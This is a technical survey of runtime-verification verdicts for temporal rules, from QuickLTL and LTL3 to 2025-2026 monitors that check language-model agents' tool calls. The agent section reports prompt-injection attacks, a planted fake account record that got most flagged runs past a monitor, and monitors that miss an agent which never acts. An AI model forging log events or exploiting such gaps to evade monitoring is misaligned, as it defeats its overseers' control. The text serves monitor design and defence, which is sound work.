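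*Alignment monitoring* (2025) describes a monitor that could detect such a break. It scores how well a given probabilistic model fits the running system and, after each new state, returns an interval that contains the true score with high probability. In tests on a standard suite of probabilistic models, it detected a poor fit early. An operator using such a monitor could stop relying on predictions once the agent no longer behaved like its model. This requires a model of the agent, which Esparza and Fischer's method does not need.

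## 2022 to 2026: rules that say how long to watch before presuming

*Quickstrom* (O'Connor and Wickström, 2022) presents a tool that tests web applications by clicking and typing at random, then checks the resulting traces against temporal rules. Its logic, QuickLTL, has the four verdicts of RV-LTL, but the engineer also attaches numbers to the operators in a rule to set how many states the tool must observe before it may give a presumptive verdict. This design relies on the tool's control of the program, which lets it lengthen a trace that is too short to judge. A monitor that only observes has to judge whatever trace it gets.

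### A verdict that follows the last state

O'Connor and Wickström object that RV-LTL takes its presumptive verdicts from a logic for finished traces, although the trace is unfinished. Their example is a menu that a web page keeps disabling and enabling again. Amjad and colleagues repeat the argument with a light that alternates between on and off, and the rule GF On, which requires the light to be on infinitely often. LTL3 returns "?" after every prefix. FLTL accepts the rule only if the light is on at the last step, so RV-LTL alternates between "presumably true" and "presumably false". The verdict depends only on when the observation stops, even though the light works correctly throughout.

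Alternating verdicts are acceptable for this rule by the standard of Morgenstern and colleagues, because positive verdicts keep recurring. But a test has to end and report one verdict, and if it ends while the menu is disabled, the tool reports a fault that doesn't exist. O'Connor and Wickström conclude that the right moment to stop depends on the rule, so the rule should specify it.

### Numbers on the operators

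In QuickLTL, the tool must check at least n states before it presumes that Gₙ φ is true or that Fₙ φ is false. "Until" also takes a number. The menu rule becomes G₁₀₀ F₅ enabled.

The numbers rely on a third version of "next", the required next, written ⊙ φ. At the end of a trace, the strong next defaults to false and the weak next to true, but the required next has no default, so the tool must perform another action to produce a next state. Negation turns a strong next into a weak one and vice versa, but ¬⊙ φ is equivalent to ⊙ ¬φ, as in ordinary LTL.

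| Operator | With the number 0 | With a higher number |
|---|---|---|
| always | G₀ φ = φ ∧ X̄ G₀ φ | Gₙ₊₁ φ = φ ∧ ⊙ Gₙ φ |
| eventually | F₀ φ = φ ∨ X F₀ φ | Fₙ₊₁ φ = φ ∨ ⊙ Fₙ φ |

When the number is 0, these are the operators of FLTL. F₃ a unfolds into a ∨ ⊙(a ∨ ⊙(a ∨ ⊙ F₀ a)), so the tool has to read three more states after the one where the count starts. The number sets only the earliest point at which the tool may presume failure, so a report thirty states later still makes F₃ a true.

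The engineer has to know roughly how the program behaves to choose how long to watch. O'Connor and Wickström specify a three-minute egg timer with the rule G₄₀₀(start → F₃₆₀ time = 0), which allows 360 states for 180 one-second ticks. A correct timer can still fail this rule if it counts only whole seconds, because a user who keeps pressing start and stop quickly enough can prevent it from ever reaching zero. O'Connor and Wickström therefore test the rule without the stop button. Bartocci and colleagues would infer the expected wait from earlier waits in the trace, so the engineer doesn't have to guess, but the monitor has no earlier waits to use at the start.

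### The two runs, state by state

Quickstrom evaluates rules by formula progression, a method that Froduald Kabanza and colleagues introduced for planning. Leucker's procedure for FLTL4 works in much the same way. After each state, the tool rewrites the rule into what the rest of the trace must satisfy:

1. Unfold each temporal operator by one step and evaluate the propositions in the current state. Everything that remains open now stands behind a next operator.
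2. Simplify. If only "true" or "false" is left, the verdict is conclusive. If the formula is still open but contains no required next, the tool may stop. It then replaces each weak-next part with true and each strong-next part with false, and the result is the presumptive verdict.
3. If a required next remains, perform another action, remove the next operators and start again with the new state.

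For the agent, let φ be G₀(r → F₃ a), the response rule with a count of three. The late run goes as follows:

| Step | State | Formula left after simplifying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {r} | ⊙ F₂ a ∧ X̄ φ | none yet |
| 2 | { } | ⊙ F₁ a ∧ X̄ φ | none yet |
| 3 | {a} | X̄ φ | presumably true |
| 4 | {r} | ⊙ F₂ a ∧ X̄ φ | none yet |
| 5 | { } | ⊙ F₁ a ∧ X̄ φ | none yet |
| 6 | { } | ⊙ F₀ a ∧ X̄ φ | none yet |
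| 7 | { } | X F₀ a ∧ X̄ φ | presumably false |

At step 7 the count has run out. Only a strong next and a weak next remain, and the strong next makes the conjunction presumably false.

The regular run is the same up to step 5. The report at step 6 removes the open obligation and leaves X̄ φ, so the rule is presumably true. The new task at step 7 brings back ⊙ F₂ a ∧ X̄ φ, and the tool must continue. If the report comes at step 9, as Alice expects, the rule is presumably true again. If no report has come by step 10, the rule is presumably false.

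This separates the two runs, but the result depends on the number. With F₀, both runs end on "presumably false", as in RV-LTL. With F₄, neither run has a verdict at step 7. With F₁, the runs differ at step 7, but in the regular run the tool could already have stopped at step 2 or 5, one step before the agent's report, and reported a presumed failure.

### When nobody can supply the next state

If an operator killed the agent at step 7, there is no step 8, so the rule will never have a QuickLTL verdict for the regular run. The simplest report is that the trace ended too early, with one open task that still had three steps to go.

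An operator who needs more than that could finish the calculation twice, treating every required next as true the first time and as false the second. If the two results agree, the missing states don't affect the verdict. For the regular run they disagree, so the verdict depends on whether one excuses a task that the shutdown cut short. This is Eisner and colleagues' choice between the weak and strong views, applied only to obligations whose count is still running. Excusing such tasks gives Alice's verdicts of "presumably true" for the regular run and "presumably false" for the late one. If the shutdown is planned, the operator can avoid the problem by sending no new tasks and waiting until no required next is left.

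The double calculation would also fix a weakness in the procedure. Suppose the menu is disabled and stays disabled. Under G₁₀₀ F₅ enabled, every new state starts another count of five, so the formula always contains a required next, even after the first count has run out. If the tool follows the procedure literally, it can never stop and report the fault that the rule is meant to catch. The same happens with the response rule if the agent has crashed and a new task arrives at every step. With the double calculation, both rules come out presumably false, because a single expired count makes the whole conjunction false.

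It doesn't settle the case of the two users whose tasks always overlap. They get their reports after one step, but there is always a new task whose count is still running. The two results disagree at every step, and the operator has to decide whether to excuse the newest task.

Wickström (2025), in *Computer Says No*, describes a later version of the checker with the same stopping test. It says "probably" where the report has "presumably", and its main addition is an explanation. When a rule fails, the checker keeps the parts of the formula that contributed to the failure and turns them into an English sentence with the values it observed. In one example, the message names two values that should eventually have occurred together and adds that the checker had looked for them since state 0. For a presumptive verdict, this is useful information. An operator who reads "presumably false" mainly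 wants to know which obligation is open and since when. (The post lists "definitely false" as the default for strong next, but its stopping function returns only "probably" verdicts, so this is likely a slip.)

### Forty-three to-do lists

O'Connor and Wickström tried Quickstrom on TodoMVC, a collection of to-do-list applications for comparing web frameworks. Independent developers build the applications with different frameworks from one English specification. O'Connor and Wickström translated most of that specification into 300 lines of formal rules, leaving out the requirement that the list survive a page reload. They tested 43 implementations, excluding those that were non-standard, would not start, had unsuitable page markup or lacked a version they could run.

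| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Beta | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| All | 23 | 20 | 43 |

In the paper's results, 47% of implementations failed. The paper variously calls this "almost half" and "over one third", and Wickström (2026) recalls it as more than half in *There and Back Again*. Mature implementations failed about as often as beta ones, and all three reference versions in plain JavaScript failed.

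The faults fall into 14 kinds. Three are missing features or page elements, such as absent filter controls. Three are simple bugs, such as accepting a blank item. Another seven take an unusual sequence of actions to expose. The most common, found in four implementations, clears unsubmitted text when the user changes the filter or removes the last item. To trigger the hardest to find, the user must add an item, double-click it, erase its text and press Enter. The item seems to be gone, but clicking "toggle all" brings it back. The last kind may not be a real fault. One application briefly shows an empty list while adding an item, which the formal rules forbid but the English specification doesn't mention.

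They also measured how the numbers on the operators affect running time and accuracy, testing each implementation ten times at each setting. Running time grew linearly with the number, while accuracy grew only logarithmically. At 50, Quickstrom could find every fault, but it often missed the harder ones. At 100, the default, it reliably found the vast majority of faults, and a test of a faultless application took about 42 seconds. The miss rate is the share of tests that passed on implementations Quickstrom had found faulty, so it leaves out any fault that no test found.

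This is good evidence that random testing against temporal rules finds real bugs. It provides little evidence about presumptive failures, because the TodoMVC rules are all safety rules. Every failure Quickstrom reported was a conclusive "false" with a concrete counterexample, and an LTL3 monitor would have given the same verdict. The numbers only set how long a test had to run before it could pass. The flashing-light problem, which motivated QuickLTL, did not arise in the experiment.

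Quickstrom's successor, Bombadil, lets engineers state a limit in seconds. An example in Antithesis' *Bombadil manual* requires every error message to disappear within five seconds. Seconds suit an agent better than states, since three steps may take it a moment or an hour. But this limit is a deadline within the rule itself. If the message is still there after five seconds, nothing later can repair the violation. A response rule with such a limit is therefore a safety rule, and a monitor can reach a conclusive "false" on it, but the operator has to count a task answered one second late as a violation.

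### Building LTL3 from its parts

Formula progression works through a rule piece by piece. Bauer and colleagues had ruled out defining LTL3 this way, because the verdicts on a rule's parts do not determine the verdict on the whole rule. Amjad, O'Connor and colleagues nevertheless published such a definition in 2024 and built a wider theory on it in 2026.

Their central notion is the definitive prefix. A finite trace is definitive for a set of infinite traces if every infinite continuation of it belongs to the set. Both of a formula's sets, the traces that confirm it and those that refute it, include their own definitive prefixes. The sets for a compound formula come from the sets for its parts:

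- For ¬φ, swap the two sets.
- For φ ∨ ψ, a trace refutes the formula if it refutes both parts. To get the confirming set, take the traces that confirm either part and add every prefix that is definitive for this combined set.
- For X φ, take the traces that belong to the corresponding set for φ once their first state is removed.
- For φ U ψ, the confirming set collects the traces that confirm ψ after k steps and φ at every step before that, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and again adds the definitive prefixes.

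The added prefixes solve the problem with "or". The empty trace, before the first state, is in the confirming set of neither F a nor F ¬a. But every infinite trace confirms one or the other, so the empty trace is definitive for F a ∨ F ¬a, which is true from the start. With F a ∨ F d, a trace in which the agent never reports and never deletes confirms neither part, so the empty trace is not added to the confirming set and the verdict is "?".

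Both groups are right because Bauer and colleagues considered only combinations of verdicts, while Amjad and colleagues use whole sets of traces, which contain information that the verdicts leave out. Amjad and colleagues also prove that the infinite traces in each set determine the rest of that set, and conclude that LTL3 is a more detailed presentation of ordinary LTL, not a separate logic.

The sets are usually infinite, so a monitor cannot simply store them, but in practice it can use formula progression instead. Andreas Bauer and Yliès Falcone had stated without proof that formula progression gives the verdicts of LTL3. Amjad and colleagues prove that a prefix confirms a rule exactly when the formula left over is true on every trace, and refutes it exactly when that formula is false on every trace. The tool still has to detect such formulas. Quickstrom simplifies only with basic identities,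 so it does not reduce X a ∨ X ¬a to true until it reads another state.

With every number set to 0 and only basic simplification, QuickLTL's procedure behaves like FLTL4, which is impartial but does not anticipate. This qualifies O'Connor and Wickström's description of QuickLTL as a superset of RV-LTL. A complete simplifier could translate the formula and its negation into automata and check whether either accepts nothing, but this is slow. Some simplification is necessary because the formula can otherwise grow exponentially with the number of steps. O'Connor and Wickström report that simplifying after each state avoided this growth in their case studies, where traces rarely exceeded a few hundred states.

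### Where the fourth verdict adds information

Amjad and colleagues observe that an undecided safety rule can only be presumably true, and an undecided co-safety rule only presumably false. This can fail for rules with a next operator, such as G X a. Suppose FLTL rejects a safety rule without "next" after some prefix. Then the trace that extends the prefix by repeating its last state forever violates the rule, and because it is a safety rule, some finite number of repetitions already makes a bad prefix. Repeating a state does not change whether a formula without "next" holds, so the original prefix is bad too. LTL3 therefore returns "false", which means the rule was not undecided. The result for co-safety rules follows by negation.

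For these two classes, RV-LTL adds only a label to LTL3. An operator who knows that the consent rule is a safety rule can already read "?" as "no breach so far", and can read "?" on F a as "no report so far". Splitting the middle verdict in two adds information only for rules above these classes, such as the sandbox rule and the response rule.

Amjad and colleagues believe that RV-LTL can also have an inductive semantics, with four sets for each formula, two of them definitive. Whether this works depends on what the other two sets contain. The construction is easy if they hold the traces that FLTL accepts and those it rejects, because FLTL is already inductive. One builds the sets for LTL3 and FLTL side by side, then reads the RV-LTL verdict from them.

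With one set for each of the four verdicts, the construction fails for some rules with a next operator. RV-LTL returns "true" for both X true and the constant true after every prefix with at least one state, so both have the same four sets. But they give different verdicts when combined with G p, where p means that the agent is idle. After one idle step, X true ∧ G p is presumably false, because X true is false in FLTL when there is no next state, while true ∧ G p is presumably true. The sets for the parts therefore don't determine the verdict on the whole. Even if it worked, an inductive definition would leave RV-LTL's verdicts unchanged, so the verdict on the flashing light would still follow the last state.

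## 2025 and 2026: the verdicts that monitors of language-model agents return

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for another program to send an email, move money or delete a file. A monitor between the agent and its tools can read each call and block it before it takes effect. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built or tested monitors that check such agents against formal temporal rules. Most of these monitors check whether the history so far permits the current call, and return yes or no. Two of them also return a verdict on duties the agent has not yet carried out.

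### Rules about the past

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give a simple example. An agent may export an object only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. A step breaks this rule if it satisfies

export(o) ∧ ¬ONCE[0,24] consent(o)

where o is the object and ONCE[0,24] means "at some point in the last 24 hours". The formula belongs to metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which adds time limits and data values to temporal logic. An existing monitor called MonPoly reads a log and reports each step that satisfies the formula:

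| Hour | Event | Age of the latest consent | MonPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent | 0 hours | silent |
| 12 | export | 12 hours | silent |
| 48 | export | 48 hours | violation |
| 50 | consent | 0 hours | silent |
| 60 | export | 10 hours | silent |

The answer at hour 48 is final because the formula mentions only events up to that hour, and the favourable answer at hour 12 is final for the same reason. The consent at hour 50 permits the export at hour 60, but it does not fall within the 24 hours before the earlier export. A question about the past therefore has a definite answer at every step, so the monitor never needs to return a "presumably" verdict.

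The full rule still applies to future exports, since it requires each one to have a recent consent. But it is a safety rule, so until an export occurs without a recent consent, RV-LTL returns "presumably true", which gives the operator no more information than MonPoly does by reporting nothing.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote this log themselves, because none of the three attack benchmarks they examined records timestamps. On the benchmarks they tested five simpler rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as a deletion, a payment or an export. They replayed recorded runs and counted how many broke at least one rule:

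| Recorded runs | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|
| STAC: 483 chains of harmless-looking calls that end in a harmful one | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo: 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, hidden in text the agent reads | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo: 123 GPT-4o runs without an attack | 29.3% |
| R-Judge: 301 agent records labelled unsafe | 23.6% |
| R-Judge: 270 agent records labelled safe | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals because the user speaks only once, at the start. The condition "no earlier approval" is therefore always true, and the monitor flags every payment or export it recognises, as a list of keywords would. A definite verdict can still be uninformative if the log lacks the events the rule depends on.

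Kekatos and colleagues got better results on the banking runs with a rule that used information present in the logs. They replaced "no earlier approval" with "no earlier record of this payee". The new rule flagged 24% of harmless runs, down from 44%, and caught 70% of successful attacks, down from 79.2%. But when they planted one line that looked like an account record, 94% of the flagged runs passed. Counting only records returned by the agent's own lookups prevented this. A verdict about the past is final for the recorded trace, but it can be wrong if an attacker writes false events into that trace.

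In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule failed before the last harmful call. In another 17.7%, a rule failed only at that call, which a monitor could still block if it checks calls before they run. In the rest, no rule failed. These were replays, so they don't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

### Refusing a call before it runs

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls while the model is writing each call. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C steers the model towards one that complies. The paper reports 100% conformance and no harm in both ordinary and adversarial tests.

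TemporalGuard, by Cohen and colleagues, applies the same idea to conversations. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports that TemporalGuard treats a conversation as a trace, turns messages into propositions and checks safety rules in past-time LTL. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), TemporalGuard enforces these rules on the conversation up to the moment of the check.

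Suppose an agent requests a repair without approval, the monitor blocks it, and the agent then obtains approval and asks again. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that a monitor for "the agent never requests an unapproved repair" correctly stays at "violated" after the first request. If the system blocks every call while that verdict stands, it also blocks the second, legitimate request, a problem that doesn't arise with a passive monitor. A monitor that checks only whether the current request has a recent approval can refuse the first request and permit the second. The operator may want both monitors, the first for the audit record and the second for control.

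Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, lets each monitor keep its own logic and verdicts, and translates the verdicts into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error" before a controlled call runs. In one test, a past-time monitor allowed a repair only if the last six recorded steps included an approval and the last three included a checkpoint. A second monitor checked the content and destination of reports. Across seven scripted runs with 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe, each monitor alone let two unsafe calls through. Together they stopped all six and blocked no safe call. Because the runs were scripted, they give little evidence of how often real agents make such mistakes.

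The operator has to decide in advance how the system handles an "inconclusive" verdict. It can "fail open" and permit the call, or "fail closed" and block it. Neither setting works for an LTL3 monitor of the response rule, which returns "?" after every prefix, so the system would either permit every call or block every call.

### RV-LTL's symbols with another meaning

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses all four RV-LTL verdicts, but its "presumably" verdicts are unrelated to the end of the trace. The simulated agents plan medical evacuations and military supply. Before each call, three separate monitors check where people or data would go, what happened earlier, and the content of the texts. The system applies the call to a copy of the simulated world, takes the worst of the three verdicts,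 and carries out the call only if that verdict permits it.

For Kekatos and colleagues, a verdict is presumptive if it rests on a heuristic, here a list of keywords that may indicate a casualty's identity or a forbidden cargo. Further steps cannot overturn the verdict, though a better text classifier might. The researchers explain that the usual meaning of "presumably" doesn't apply because all their rules concern the past or the current state.

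In each of two mission settings, all nine scripted attacks succeeded without a monitor. With all three monitors and a policy of refusing only definite violations, one attack still got past the automatic block. The only evidence against it came from the keyword test, so the system referred it to a person. When the policy also refused presumptive violations, no attack succeeded. Neither policy blocked any of the nine harmless runs in either setting.

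The paper acknowledges that its system cannot express the rule "the casualty must reach a surgical facility". If this rule were added, "presumably false" could mean either that the casualty has not arrived yet or that a keyword match suggests a violation. The system would then need separate labels for the state of the rule and the quality of the evidence.

One rule requires the agent to evacuate urgent casualties within an hour. The monitor checks this rule only at launch, by testing whether the casualty report is less than an hour old. It therefore detects a late launch but not an agent that never launches.

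In a related test, a scripted planner ran 400 simulated missions with the monitors on and broke no rules. It delivered the casualty's record in 340 missions and gave up on the other 60, which was correct because no permitted facility was within reach. But the monitors would also have reported no violations if the planner had simply stopped trying.

### Duties that the past cannot settle

Many instructions to an agent have this form: "finish the task", "release the database lock", "report back", "undo the temporary change". The first is the formula F done, and the others are usually response rules. While the agent holds the lock, the events so far don't determine whether the agent will release it.

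A past-time monitor can still check whether the agent has taken a lock and not released it since. The answer is yes or no at every step and matches FLTL's verdict on the response rule. But an agent that still holds a lock has not yet broken the rule. If the monitor refused every call while the agent held a lock, the agent could not do the work for which it took the lock. Refusing calls also has no effect on an agent that makes none.

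An operator can turn such a duty into a safety rule by setting a deadline, like Bombadil's limit in seconds, or by adding an exit check that stops the agent from ending its session while it holds a lock. The exit check works well if the agent ends the session itself, but it does nothing if the operator kills the process, because the agent then never requests an exit.

### Two monitors that track open duties

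*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) adopts LTL3 directly. Its system, TRAC, returns "Satisfied", "Violated" or "Not violated or satisfied yet" after each step of a live run or a stored log. A language model or a simple program labels what happened at each step, and TRAC then computes the verdict by formula progression. One variant resets the rule after a violation so that it can detect later violations.

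Their opening example is a response rule that requires the agent to eventually pay any valid invoice that arrives. As a standing rule for all invoices, it gets the verdict "Not violated or satisfied yet" after every prefix. An auditor who opens last year's closed log gets the same verdict for an invoice that nobody paid. TRAC can also sample possible next steps and estimate the risk of a violation, but this doesn't help with a rule that never becomes "Violated".

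In tests on three simulated environments, small models that only labelled events for TRAC were better at finding violations than the largest models judging the logs on their own. This is good evidence for leaving the temporal reasoning to a formal monitor. The tests don't show whether three verdicts are enough, because the correct answers came from the same kind of monitor with perfect labels.

In another experiment, Alamdari and colleagues asked models whether a complete trace contained an event A followed later by an event B. Small models made more errors once about ten steps separated the two events. The answer key has only two values, and a trace without the pattern counts as "not satisfied". LTL3 would return "?" for that trace, since the pattern could still appear if the trace continued. The experiment therefore uses the completed-trace reading, unlike TRAC.

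Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, start from the four temporary and permanent verdicts for finite traces. Each contract in their system, ContrAgent, has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet. ContrAgent reduces the verdicts on these two formulas to one of three values:

- IDLE, if the assumption is permanently violated;
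- FAIL, if the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not;
- ACTIVE, in every other case.

If the agent has taken a lock and not released it, the guarantee is temporarily violated and the contract is ACTIVE. The contract is also ACTIVE when the agent holds no lock, so ContrAgent returns the same value in both cases, even though its calculation distinguishes them.

The difference appears when the session ends. ContrAgent first reminds the agent of every open duty, then returns FAIL for any duty still undone. This suits an agent that ends its own session, but if the operator kills the agent, the reminder comes too late for the agent to act on it.

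On SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, Xiao and colleagues found that ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks that the agent left undone from 32% to 98%. Success on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. On R-Judge, ContrAgent caught 87% of unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct. MonPoly, using five general rules, caught only 23.6%. But Xiao and colleagues built their contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, so the choice of rules probably explains more of the gap than the choice of verdicts. These figures don't show how well ContrAgent handles duties that are still open when a session ends.

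The table compares what an operator would learn about an open duty from the monitors with the most detailed verdicts.

| Monitor | Logic | When it judges | Verdicts | While a duty is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonPoly, as used by Kekatos and colleagues | MFOTL, past conditions | after the run | violation or silence | silence |
| AgenticRV, by Ferrando | any; tested with past-time rules | before each controlled call | permit, reject, inconclusive, error | depends on the monitor connected to it |
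| Evacuation and supply monitor, by Kekatos and colleagues | past-time rules, with checks on places and texts | before each call | RV-LTL's four, with "presumably" for heuristic evidence | no verdict, since it cannot express the duty |
| TRAC, by Alamdari and colleagues | LTL3 | after each step, or on a log | satisfied, violated, not yet either | not yet either |
| ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues | LTL on finite traces | before each call and at the session's end | IDLE, ACTIVE, FAIL | ACTIVE, then FAIL if the session ends |

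None of these monitors gives the operator RV-LTL's presumptive verdicts in their original sense.

### One run, stopped at two different steps

The following example is invented and does not come from any of these papers. An agent maintains a database under three rules. It must never delete anything without consent, G(d → c). It must release every lock it takes, G(lock → F release). It must keep reporting, G F a. The monitor only observes the agent's actions and doesn't block them.

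| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | takes a lock | deletes a table, with consent | reports | releases the lock | deletes a table, without consent |

The operator considers stopping the agent after step 3 and again after step 5. The two-valued monitor uses FLTL, the three-valued one LTL3 and the four-valued one RV-LTL.

| Stop after | Rule | Two values | Three values | Four values |
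|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 3 | no deletion without consent | true | ? | presumably true |
| step 3 | release every lock | false | ? | presumably false |
| step 3 | keep reporting | true | ? | presumably true |
| step 5 | no deletion without consent | false | false | false |
| step 5 | release every lock | true | ? | presumably true |
| step 5 | keep reporting | false | ? | presumably false |

After step 3, the two-valued monitor returns "false" for the lock. An operator who takes this for a breach might kill the agent, which would turn a temporary lock into a lasting one. The three-valued monitor gives no warning about the lock. The four-valued monitor shows that the rule fails if the run ends here, but that the agent can still satisfy it. The operator then has good reason to wait for the release at step 4, or to tell the agent to release the lock and then stop.

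After step 5, the two-valued monitor returns "false" twice, although only the deletion is irreversible. The three-valued monitor reports the deletion, which is reason enough to stop the agent, but it doesn't show whether a lock is still open. The four-valued monitor shows that the breach is final and that stopping now leaves no lock open.

The four-valued monitor also returns "presumably false" for the reports, as it did for the lock after step 3. Here that verdict means only that the last step contained no report. It doesn't measure how much harm an unmet duty would cause, so the operator also has to look at the rule. If the operator wants every deletion to be reported, G(d → F a) is a better rule. It is presumably true after step 3 and presumably false after step 5, when the agent has not yet reported the second deletion.

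Given the same three rules and no assumptions, ContrAgent would return ACTIVE for all of them after step 3. But its end-of-session calculation requires only the trace so far, so the operator could run it before killing the agent. The calculation would then return FAIL for the lock rule even though the agent could still release the lock.
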